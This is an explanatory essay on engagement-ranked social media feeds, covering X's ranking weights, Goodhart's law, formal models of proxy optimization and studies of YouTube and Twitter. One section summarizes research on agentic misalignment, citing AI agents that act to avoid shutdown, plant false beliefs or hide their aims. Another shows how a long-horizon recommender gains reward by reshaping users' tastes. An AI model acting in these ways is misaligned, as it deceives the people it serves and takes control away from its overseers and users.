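# Engagement Recommenders, Proxy Optimization and the Misalignment of AI Agents

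## What do engagement recommenders optimize, and what would make one an agent?

A recommender system is software that picks or ranks a few items for a user from a collection too large to browse. Recommenders build the feeds of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), and most of them rank items by predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, comments and watch time that an item will probably draw. People who argue about the risks of AI cite these feeds as evidence for opposite conclusions. Some call the engagement feed the first misaligned AI because it pursued a badly chosen objective at its users' expense, and they expect more capable AI agents to do the same. Others don't consider the feed an agent. They point out that its harms are slow, spread over millions of people and hard to blame on anyone, and they conclude that harm of this kind doesn't require an agent. Which side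 has the better case depends on what a recommender optimizes and what would make it an agent.

### One feed request, step by step

X is the easiest platform to understand because it publishes much of its code. The documentation it released in May (X, 2026) describes what happens when a user opens the "For You" feed.

The system first gathers candidates. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. The rest come from a search across the whole platform. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for every post, and the software retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from a muted or blocked account. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an undated blog walkthrough of the August 2026 version of the code, puts the pool of candidates at a few thousand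 posts, of which 50 remain after ranking and 35 reach the user's screen.

Next, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) uses the user's past engagement to estimate how likely they are to take each of several actions on each candidate post. The May documentation lists fifteen such actions, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author and lingering on the post, as well as muting, blocking and reporting. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system, so no engineer specifies what makes a post relevant.

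In a guide to recommendation algorithms for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that they essentially predict how a user will engage with a post from how similar users engaged with similar posts. He estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos. Even with this much data, the predictions are poor for any one person. Users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. Narayanan argues that recommenders are powerful in the aggregate, because they are good at finding what will catch on with a large audience or a receptive niche.

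The third step turns many predictions into one number. For each post, the software multiplies the probability of every action by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

In *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, Hutchinson (2026) listed the main weights in the August code: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. Reporting a post has a weight of −234, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. Two invented posts show how the sum works.

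| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| Score | | | 0.120 | | 0.093 |

Post B is less than half as likely to get a like, but its likely replies would easily put it ahead if it carried no risk of a report. A one-in-two-thousand chance of a report is enough to put it behind. The popular claim that one report "cancels" 468 likes is a misreading, because the weights apply to predictions about this particular viewer. According to comments in the code, rare actions need large weights because their tiny probabilities would otherwise make no difference to the total.

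The last step adjusts the scores. If one author has several candidate posts, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. Another rule can lift one little-seen post by a small author to around the fifteenth slot, and a final pass spreads out similar posts. These rules can reverse the ranking. If post A comes from an account the user doesn't follow and post B is an original post from one they do, A falls to 0.090 and B ranks first.

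Other platforms use the same basic design. From 2018 Facebook ranked by "meaningful social interactions", which Narayanan reconstructs as a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments and other reactions, adjusted for how close the user is to the poster. YouTube ranks by expected watch time. It ranked by click-through rate until 2012, but switched after clickbait thumbnails spread across the site.

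The model learns the probabilities, but people set the weights and keep changing them. In the code that Twitter released in 2023, a like counted half as much as a retweet and a reply counted 27 times as much, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. A reply was therefore worth 54 likes, compared with 10 in August 2026. The changes have since sped up. Peter Mick, a user who tracks each release, reported in early December (*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*) that the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in four steps, while the weight on a like had risen to 0.708.

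### Why platforms settle for engagement

Platforms want advertising revenue and users who come back, not likes for their own sake, and some of their staff also have civic aims. But as Narayanan explains, none of these goals helps software decide which post to show one person at one moment. If a user cancels an account in March, the platform can't tell from its data which of the thousands of posts since January drove them off. Engagement, by contrast, is a score built only from what the user does from moment to moment, so every post shown produces a result the system can learn from.

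Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimizes in place of what its owners want. The engineers know this. Facebook's adjustment for closeness, for example, is redundant in theory, because if people prefer posts from friends to posts from brands, the model should learn that from their behavior. Narayanan interprets the adjustment as a deliberate attempt to counteract engagement optimization, giving up some interaction now in the hope of long-term satisfaction that the algorithm cannot measure.

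### Reward now and reward later

Some recommenders try to take the longer view into account, and the tool for that is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A few of its terms are needed later. At each step the learner observes a *state*, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, which is just a number. In a feed, the state is whatever the system has on record about the user, the action is the choice of what to show, and the reward is the engagement that follows. The rule the learner ends up with, from states to actions, is its *policy*. Training favors policies that collect a high total:

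total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the learner is myopic. With γ close to 1, the learner has a long horizon, and its choices get credit for rewards that come much later. Ranking each post by the viewer's predicted response to that post, as in the X pipeline above, is myopic.

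Suppose a feed can show a user one of two kinds of video. The first earns 1 point on every visit and leaves the user's tastes alone. The second earns only 0.8 on the first visit, but it shifts the user's tastes so that every later visit earns 1.2. A myopic learner picks the first kind. A learner with a discount factor γ of 0.9 picks the second, because its discounted total is 11.6 rather than 10. The second kind has the higher total whenever γ is above 0.5. Neither total depends on whether the user would welcome the change. A myopic learner might also alter people's tastes as a side effect of what it shows them, but its training doesn't reward it for doing so.

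### Agency by degrees

Reinforcement learning textbooks call any such learner an "agent", whatever its horizon. That definition is too broad to help here, since even a thermostat-like system that learned from rewards would qualify. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) give a more useful account in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They name four characteristics and treat a system as more agentic the more of them it has, especially in combination, rather than drawing a line between agents and everything else.

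*Underspecification* is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal its operators give it without their specifying concretely how. A recommender designed to raise engagement, with no list of topics or tones to favor, is underspecified to some degree.

*Directness of impact* is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world without a human intervening. A feed that reaches users without an editor reviewing it is direct in this sense.

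*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Sorting every candidate by one score is an example.

*Long-term planning* is the degree to which the system makes decisions that depend on one another over time to reach a goal, or makes predictions over a long horizon. A recommender would show it by serving a less engaging video today to make next month's visits longer.

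A system can have some of the four without the others. Many factory robots run for long stretches with no operator, but Chan and colleagues still deny them agency because the robots work within strict confines and affect only the product they are making. The scheme also has nothing to do with consciousness or blame. Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" to counter the idea that developers fully control what their systems do, and they insist that people are still responsible. They also grant that automated decision systems in general, including recommenders, can do similar diffuse and long-term harm, a concession that matters a good deal to the second camp.

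### What "misaligned" means

"Misaligned" is as hard to define as "agent." *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects competing definitions, some of which place misalignment in a system's goals and others in its behavior. According to that paper, the definitions agree only that the goals or behavior are unintended or undesirable from a human point of view. Recommenders easily meet such a low standard, so calling them misaligned tells us little.

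The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions, and describes two ways this can happen. In goal misspecification, people give the model a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the one they meant. In goal misgeneralization, the model learns the wrong goal from its training. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. An engagement feed, if it is misaligned at all, looks like a case of misspecification, because its score was a proxy from the start and the model can do harm even when it predicts clicks accurately.

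Agentic misalignment is a narrower category, covering harm from an AI agent that chooses actions to pursue a goal its developers or users do not endorse. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, distinguish it from harmful compliance, in which a model does damage by carrying out a harmful request. An agentically misaligned model acts on its own motivation, against the user's instructions. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate computers, stresses that the action is deliberate and goal-directed and takes control away from the user. Its examples are agents that act to avoid shutdown, plant false beliefs to get a result, or hide their aims from their developers.

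A feed is a difficult case here because its developers and users want different things. The company sets the ranking weights, which most users never see. A ranking can match the company's instructions exactly and still lead toward outcomes its users would reject if asked.

### Three candidate causes

Harm from a feed can have at least three sources, and people arguing about recommenders often shift from one to another.

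One possible cause of the harm is selection pressure on a proxy. Any process that selects strongly for engagement will find items that score well but serve people badly, whether it uses a neural network, a spreadsheet or an editor tracking clicks. If this is the cause, a better proxy or weaker selection should reduce the harm, and the harm can occur without a more sophisticated learner.

Another possible explanation for the harm is that the system itself is an agent. The harm would then come from what the software has learned to do over time, such as steering people toward tastes that are easier to satisfy. If so, the harm should grow with the learner's horizon, and a myopic learner trained on the same signal should cause less of it.

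The third is the company. Its managers choose the objective, set the weights and decide which side effects to tolerate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes how Twitter in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. That multiplier did not come from a learning process. If choices like this cause most of the harm, the same software should behave quite differently under different managers.

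Real cases mix the three. Mick reports that in November 2026 X added labels to its code for posts that fish for replies. The labels were switched off at first, but since a release in early December the system has checked for them as it builds a feed. According to X's description, predicted replies to a labeled post do not count toward its rank, though Mick could not confirm that the rule is live because one switch is missing from the public code. This case involves proxy pressure, because a formula that rewards replies gave authors good reason to chase them, and also a decision by the company, which chose the remedy.

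The source of political slant is harder to identify. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that earlier versions of the code openly favored posts by Elon Musk, the platform's owner. It argues that in the current version the bias is in the trained model, which has learned to favor whatever draws attention, and that populist and right-wing accounts draw a disproportionate share of attention. If that is right, reading the code will no longer show how much of the slant the owner wanted and how much the proxy would have produced under any owner.

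## How can optimizing a proxy do harm when nothing plans it?

Trouble with proxies is generally called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains why the measure fails. The reasons matter here because some involve an agent, while others can arise just from sorting a list by the measure.

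### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of failure that can occur when a regulator cares about a goal but can act only on a metric. For a feed, the regulator is the platform, the metric is engagement, and the goal might be how worthwhile users find their time there.

*Regressional* failure happens because selecting for a high metric also selects for everything else that raises it. A video may top the ranking partly because viewers liked it and partly because many of them fell asleep with it running. It's probably still better than average, but not as good as you'd expect from its watch time. Every imperfect metric has this problem, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest kind of failure to overcome, because someone who knows how noisy the metric is can discount high scores.

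*Extremal* failure happens when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the metric worked. Suppose that among people who watch between ten minutes and an hour a day, those who watch longer enjoy it more. If a platform then selects videos that keep people watching for six hours, it is relying on a pattern nobody has observed at that range.

In *causal* failure, the platform's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. If people finish the videos they like, finishing a video is a fair sign of liking it. Once the platform turns on autoplay, more videos run to the end without being any better, so finishing becomes a weaker sign of liking.

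*Adversarial* failure happens when other people respond to the metric for their own ends. For example, some authors on X fish for replies, and YouTube dropped click-through rate because of clickbait thumbnails. One version is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly apocryphal story in which the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the regressional and extremal kinds require only selection pressure. The adversarial kind requires agents, but on a feed these can be the people who post. None of the four kinds requires the ranking software to plan ahead.

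A metric can fail without doing harm. In the purely regressional case, stronger selection still produces more of the goal, though less than the metric indicates. Stronger selection makes users worse off only if the other things that raise the metric are bad for them or displace something good.

### A feed that only sorts

An invented example shows how little machinery this takes. Every item on a feed has some value V and some bait D, such as a misleading headline or an insult that is hard to ignore. Both raise engagement equally, but bait costs the user something:

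engagement E = V + D

welfare U = V − kD

The number k is the harm done by one unit of bait. V and D are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The feed measures E for every candidate and shows the user the one with the highest E. It does not learn, plan or model the user.

Suppose an item has engagement e. Since value and bait contribute equally, the best guess is that e/2 came from each. The item's expected welfare is therefore e/2 − k(e/2), or (1 − k)e/2. On average, more engaging items are worse for the user if k is above 1 and better if k is below 1.

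The top item's engagement averages about 2.18 when the feed picks from 10 items, 3.55 from 100 and 4.58 from 1,000. The first two columns of results below follow from the formula, and the last adds a complication.

| Items to choose from | Welfare, k = 1.5 | Welfare, k = 0.5 | Welfare, k = 0.5, with rare extreme bait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.54 | 0.54 | 0.3 |
| 100 | −0.89 | 0.89 | −1.0 |
| 1,000 | −1.15 | 1.15 | −2.9 |

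When k is 1.5, the harm more than doubles between the first row and the last, though only the number of items the feed can choose from changes. The same sorting helps users when k is 0.5, by as much as it harms them when k is 1.5.

When k is 1.5, engagement and welfare are negatively correlated before any selection, so a platform could discover the problem by surveying users about a random sample of items. In the last column, k is 0.5, but one item in 200 is extreme bait with a D of 8. Engagement and welfare are still positively correlated across the whole stock, at about 0.2, and picking the most engaging of 10 items still helps users on average. But picking the most engaging of 1,000 almost always selects extreme bait. A check on typical items would miss this problem, which is called extremal failure.

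The columns differ because of the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves results of this kind for errors that are independent of the goal. If the errors are normally distributed, the metric loses its connection to the goal only very slowly as selection tightens. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. For heavy-tailed errors, the paper suggests as a rule of thumb that with a correlation of 0.9 between metric and goal, keeping less than about the top half can backfire, and that keeping only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. X's ranker keeps roughly the top 1%. The proofs don't establish whether the errors on real feeds have such thick tails, which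 is an empirical question.

Independence is a strong assumption too, and the example above breaks it, because bait raises engagement and lowers welfare. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, do not assume independence. Their general formula for normal distributions gives the same (1 − k)/2 for the example. They show that selection helps if the goal varies more than the error does. The example does not meet this condition for any k above 0, which is why selection can help or harm there.

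Selection also acts on the software, since companies test many versions of a feed and keep the one with the best numbers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated this with 100,000 candidate algorithms and a test that underestimated how much past recommendations sway a user's stated preferences. Test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the candidate with the highest test score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the true goal. The best candidate on the true goal scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer this toy model as strong evidence about real platforms.

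Real feeds also differ from the example in that they sort by predicted engagement. Their predictions for any one person are poor, which reduces the harm. If predictions had a correlation of 0.3 with actual engagement, and picked up value and bait equally well, every figure in the k = 1.5 column would shrink to 30% of its value. The welfare of the top-ranked of 1,000 items would be −0.34 instead of −1.15, so a better predictor would make these users worse off.

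### What the score leaves out

A proxy can do harm by rewarding something bad, such as bait, but it can also do harm when everything it rewards is good. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves this for a proxy that omits some of what people care about.

In their model, L attributes describe the state of the world, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. A machine changes the state on the person's behalf, but its objective includes only J of the attributes, where J < L. The attributes draw on shared resources, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The only assumptions about how the machine works are that it moves through feasible states and that its proxy score approaches the highest reachable value.

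One of their examples is a feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The designers put revenue and engagement quality into the proxy because these are easier to measure. In the simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, and it ends up lower whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

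As an invented example, suppose every floor is zero, revenue and engagement quality start at 3, and diversity and well-being start at 6, for a total of 18. The best possible feed has all four at 5, for a total of 20. The machine may pass near that point, but its proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement quality reach about 7.07 each and diversity and well-being fall to zero, which brings the total down to 14.1.

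The omitted attributes fall to their floors because they use resources but don't count toward the proxy. Suppose the machine has settled on a state in which diversity is still above its floor. It could raise the proxy by lowering diversity slightly and spending the freed resources on revenue, so it can't have finished optimizing. This argument applies to any optimizer, even one that has no goal of reducing diversity.

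The gains from optimizing a proxy might still outweigh the loss of the omitted attributes, so the main theorem needs a further condition. For every utility level u, the set of states that the resource limit allows and whose utility is at least u must be *compact*. This means roughly that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. The theorem is that this condition holds if and only if optimizing any incomplete proxy can make utility arbitrarily low. For any level of utility, however low, optimization ends at or below it if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

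Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Compactness follows under three conditions. First, sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and eventually falls toward zero. Second, utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. Third, each extra unit of any attribute adds at least some fixed amount to the cost. A platform's first gains in revenue may then outweigh a small loss of diversity, but each later gain adds less utility, while the diversity it displaces matters at least as much as before.

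They also prove that some remedies work, under the further assumptions that utility is concave and cost is convex. If the machine can hold fixed every attribute the proxy omits, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when utility does. This is hard because the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown.

The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. If nothing limits the machine's behavior, updating guarantees nothing, and the safest policy is to switch the machine off at once, since it might badly damage an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. If the machine wastes no resources, however, a proxy built from the attributes with the highest sensitivity guarantees improvement near the current state. People can repeat this step with new proxies, provided they update the proxy often enough relative to how fast the machine changes the world. If they combine the two remedies,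 so that each new proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes and the machine holds the rest fixed, the process converges on the best possible state.

Real platforms revise their proxies, as X's frequent changes of weights show, so the main theorem, which assumes a fixed proxy optimized to its limit, does not apply to them. But the guarantee of improvement holds only if the revisions follow what users currently care about most, and a company may base them on something else.

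### Worse than what?

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth keeps the model but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. Compactness is too weak because the harm it implies depends on low floors, and real floors may be high. If all four attributes of the invented feed start at 3, for a total of 12, the machine still ends at 14.1, and users gain. Compactness is also too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

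Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest utility has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Optimizing the proxy then misses the best outcome, though it may still beat doing nothing. *Actual Balance*, which is stricter, holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Optimizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

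The feed that starts at 18 satisfies Actual Balance because, with diversity at zero, the other three attributes can add up to no more than 17.3. The feed that starts at 12 doesn't satisfy it. To check the condition on a real platform, someone could investigate whether the score omits anything whose complete loss would outweigh every gain the feed could make elsewhere. Neth finds it plausible that proxies generally omit something of this kind.

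The original model assumes that people value everything the proxy counts. Engagement doesn't quite fit, because users may value something that tends to go with clicks rather than the clicks themselves. Neth shows that the result about omitted attributes still applies to such correlated proxies. A more serious limitation is that all these results concern the long run, so we can't tell from them whether a feed turns harmful after a week or a century, or whether its owners will have replaced the score by then.

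Neth also doubts the remedies. Choosing each new proxy by sensitivity requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility, but people use proxies because they can't measure those things. Neth more modestly suggests optimizing until things get worse, then stopping to build a better proxy. Even this requires someone to notice the decline and trace it to the optimizer. That is hard with a feed, because its effects may appear late and much else in users' lives changes at the same time.

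### A well-meaning platform

Users can leave a feed that gives them nothing, but this may not be enough to protect them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, shows why. It models a platform that is designed only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do, so corporate greed can't explain any harm that results.

They model each user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and its preferences count as what the user really wants. Three numbers describe the content:

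- v, its *value*, is the average benefit system 2 gets from an item while it is still interested.
- q, its *span*, is the chance after each item that system 2 wants to continue.
- p, its *moreishness*, is the chance that an item hooks system 1, so that the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

Every item also costs the user W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is interested and gains v − W per item, for 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going, for p/(1 − p) more items on average, each costing W. Adding the phases gives

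expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 foresees all this, and if expected utility is negative, the user never opens the app.

Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5. When p is 0, the average session is 2 items long and worth 4 to the user. Raising p to 0.5 lengthens the session to 3 items but reduces its worth to 3. At p = 0.75 the user sees 5 items and gains 1, and at p = 0.8 they see 6 and gain nothing. If p rises any further, they quit. A platform watching session length would see it triple and then drop to zero without warning. When only moreishness varies, sessions are longest at the point where the user gains nothing from them.

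Users can therefore keep their expected benefit from falling below zero by leaving, but the platform can still reduce it to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues find that maximizing engagement can serve users well or badly, depending on the content. They compare feeds to party food. A host who keeps refilling the chips because guests keep eating them may not be serving the guests well, while refilling the salad is fine. They prove that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. When the two goals conflict, the most engaging content must either be more moreish than the content that maximizes utility, or have a longer span and lower value. For example, someone who wants to pair earbuds may watch five poor tutorials when one good one would have been enough. Moreishness isn't always bad, since content that hooks system 1 may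 also please system 2, up to a point.

To tell chips from salad, a platform needs evidence beyond session length. It could survey users, as researchers have done to measure gaps between engagement and preference on real feeds. It could count visitors, since long sessions are a bad sign if fewer people are coming. It could also insert breaks and see who leaves. Many platforms already run surveys, so most real platforms know more than the one in the model. The model also treats items as independent draws from an unchanging mix, but a real feed adapts during a session.

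Users might also defend themselves by refusing tempting items, which would train the feed to offer better ones. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyzes this as a game in which system 2 decides whether to engage and system 1 decides for how long. Users succeed only if they look far enough ahead, because each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now. Users who are too short-sighted end up serving the algorithm's objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces the foresight required. Shirali assumes that the algorithm correctly infers users' strategies and responds optimally, which is optimistic given how poorly real feeds predict individual behavior.

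### Feedback loops and crowds

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user browses alone. In Shirali's, the feed learns from every response and users affect how well others can steer it, but each user's interests stay fixed throughout a session. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) examines what happens when feeds and millions of users keep changing one another. Lerman identifies three mechanisms that produce "functional misalignment", a mismatch between the behavior that algorithms are built to predict and the human goals that the predictions are supposed to serve.

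*Observability mismatch* is close to Kleinberg and colleagues' idea. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and more alike across people than considered judgments, so they dominate the data and are easier to predict. *Feedback loops* magnify small early differences because the feed shapes behavior and then learns from it. This can happen without the system learning to influence anyone, though some may. *Emergent collective effects* appear when millions of people are in such loops. Lerman's examples include polarization and false beliefs about what others think.

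MusicLab, an experiment published in 2006, is Lerman's clearest case. Participants evaluated a list of songs by unknown artists, with the songs ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. Songs that got an early lead appeared higher on the list and drew more downloads as a result. A few songs came to dominate, but which ones did varied between runs of the same setup, and a song's quality was a poor guide to its success. The ranking used only a running count of downloads, with no personalization or machine learning.

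The evidence for the larger social harms is weaker. Lerman's paper is conceptual and presents no new data. It acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes poor mental health. The three mechanisms would also be hard to separate on a live platform.

Lerman argues that better prediction may speed up the harm, because a system that perfectly predicts engagement still optimizes the wrong objective. In the sorting example, this is true when k is above 1 but not when it is below. Lerman also argues that platforms can't protect diversity or stable preferences by adding them to the score, because the feedback loop itself erodes them, so the loop needs outside limits. By contrast, if the proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's four-attribute feed included diversity, diversity would settle at 5.8 instead of zero. But their model has no feedback loop, and Lerman doesn't prove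 that a diversity term must fail in a system that has one.

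## What do deployed feeds show about engagement as a proxy?

If a poor proxy causes a feed's harm, replacing the proxy should change the harm, even if the company and its software stay much the same. YouTube ran something close to this test in 2012, when it switched from ranking videos by clicks to ranking them by watch time.

### YouTube moves from clicks to minutes

YouTube originally built its suggestions to drive views. In a 2012 post explaining the change, YouTube said that this rewarded videos for attracting clicks, whether or not they held viewers' attention, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. A 2021 YouTube post describes a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a promising thumbnail and finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match, then clicks on the next suggestion and finds another video like it. The old measure would have counted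 both views as successes.

YouTube changed how it ranked suggested videos in March 2012 and later extended the change to search. The new ranking favored videos that increased total viewing, including whatever the viewer watched next. Views fell by about 20% in a single day, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), while watch time went up. Presumably, at least some of the lost clicks had been on videos that people didn't want to watch.

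YouTube took the extra watch time as a sign that viewers were happier, but watch time is also a proxy. In *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), Google's engineers wrote that they rarely observe whether users are satisfied and have to model noisy signals instead.

Watch time soon caused problems too. Some creators made their videos longer to collect more minutes, though YouTube warned that this might backfire. In 2018 the Pew Research Center followed 174,117 chains of recommendations from random starting videos and found that they led to progressively longer and more popular videos, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm Suggests Increasingly Longer Videos, Study Finds* (2018). Watch time would favor longer videos, but Pew's result doesn't show whether viewers liked them less. Critics inside and outside the company also complained that watch time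 rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, according to Fortune (2019). YouTube itself noticed sensationalist tabloid content on homepages in 2015 and began to demote it.

When the measure changed, complaints shifted from deceptive thumbnails to padding and sensationalism, as we'd expect if the proxy was a cause. But the site, its creators and its software all changed over the same years, so we can't isolate the proxy's effect.

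The results of YouTube's demotion of the tabloid videos are more informative, because YouTube kept a comparison group. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collected public and leaked evidence on changes like this one after a workshop with people from seven platforms. Three weeks after the demotion, watch time was down by 0.5%, but by three months it had recovered and risen above the comparison group's. Facebook saw the reverse when it stopped using some of its quality measures, including its clickbait penalty, to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

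Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A test that short would have favored letting clickbait through and counted against demoting the tabloid videos. Short-term engagement was a poor guide even to long-term engagement, which the companies certainly wanted.

Facebook and YouTube disagree about whether bad content is especially engaging. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterward that they dislike them. YouTube says it has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average. Both could be right, because averages can hide what happens at the top of the ranking. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 compared posts' reach with whether surveyed users considered them good or bad for the world. Posts with very high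 reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, did worse than average on both questions. This looks like extremal failure, although reach is not quite the same as engagement.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between engagement and preference directly. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to record the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

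The design separates the algorithm's influence from two other explanations for angry tweets in a feed. If they appear only because the user follows angry people, the chronological tweets will be just as angry. If the algorithm picks angrier tweets because the user prefers them, the user should say so when asked.

The table gives the difference between Twitter's ranking and the chronological feed in standard deviations. Researchers commonly call 0.2 standard deviations a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

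| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets that the algorithm chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 for each). They left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08). Under the algorithm's ranking, readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, on the theory that platforms want people to come back.

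Engagement was weakly but positively related to what people wanted across all tweets, but negatively related for political tweets. In the earlier example of a feed that only sorts, political tweets would be items with k above 1, for which stronger selection makes the user worse off. This comparison treats stated preferences as a measure of welfare, which is only roughly right.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked about twenty tweets per person by that person's stated preferences and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, sad and anxious than Twitter's selection, and happier. They were also less partisan and hostile, but almost all of that drop came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection. A feed built on stated preferences might therefore show people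 less content that challenges them.

This drawback may be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of tweets without partisan hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. Their pool of tweets was also tiny, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of it for engagement, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that news feeds curated by the participants themselves kept exposure to opposing views at a similar level. The curated feeds also resembled an engagement-maximizing feed less than random feeds did, so a high engagement ranking for a story was a reason to expect the user to rank it lower.

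One reason for the gap may be that platforms count the wrong kinds of engagement. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of 715 American users, such as caring or respect for tradition, with the values expressed in posts on their feeds. Posts from accounts the users followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

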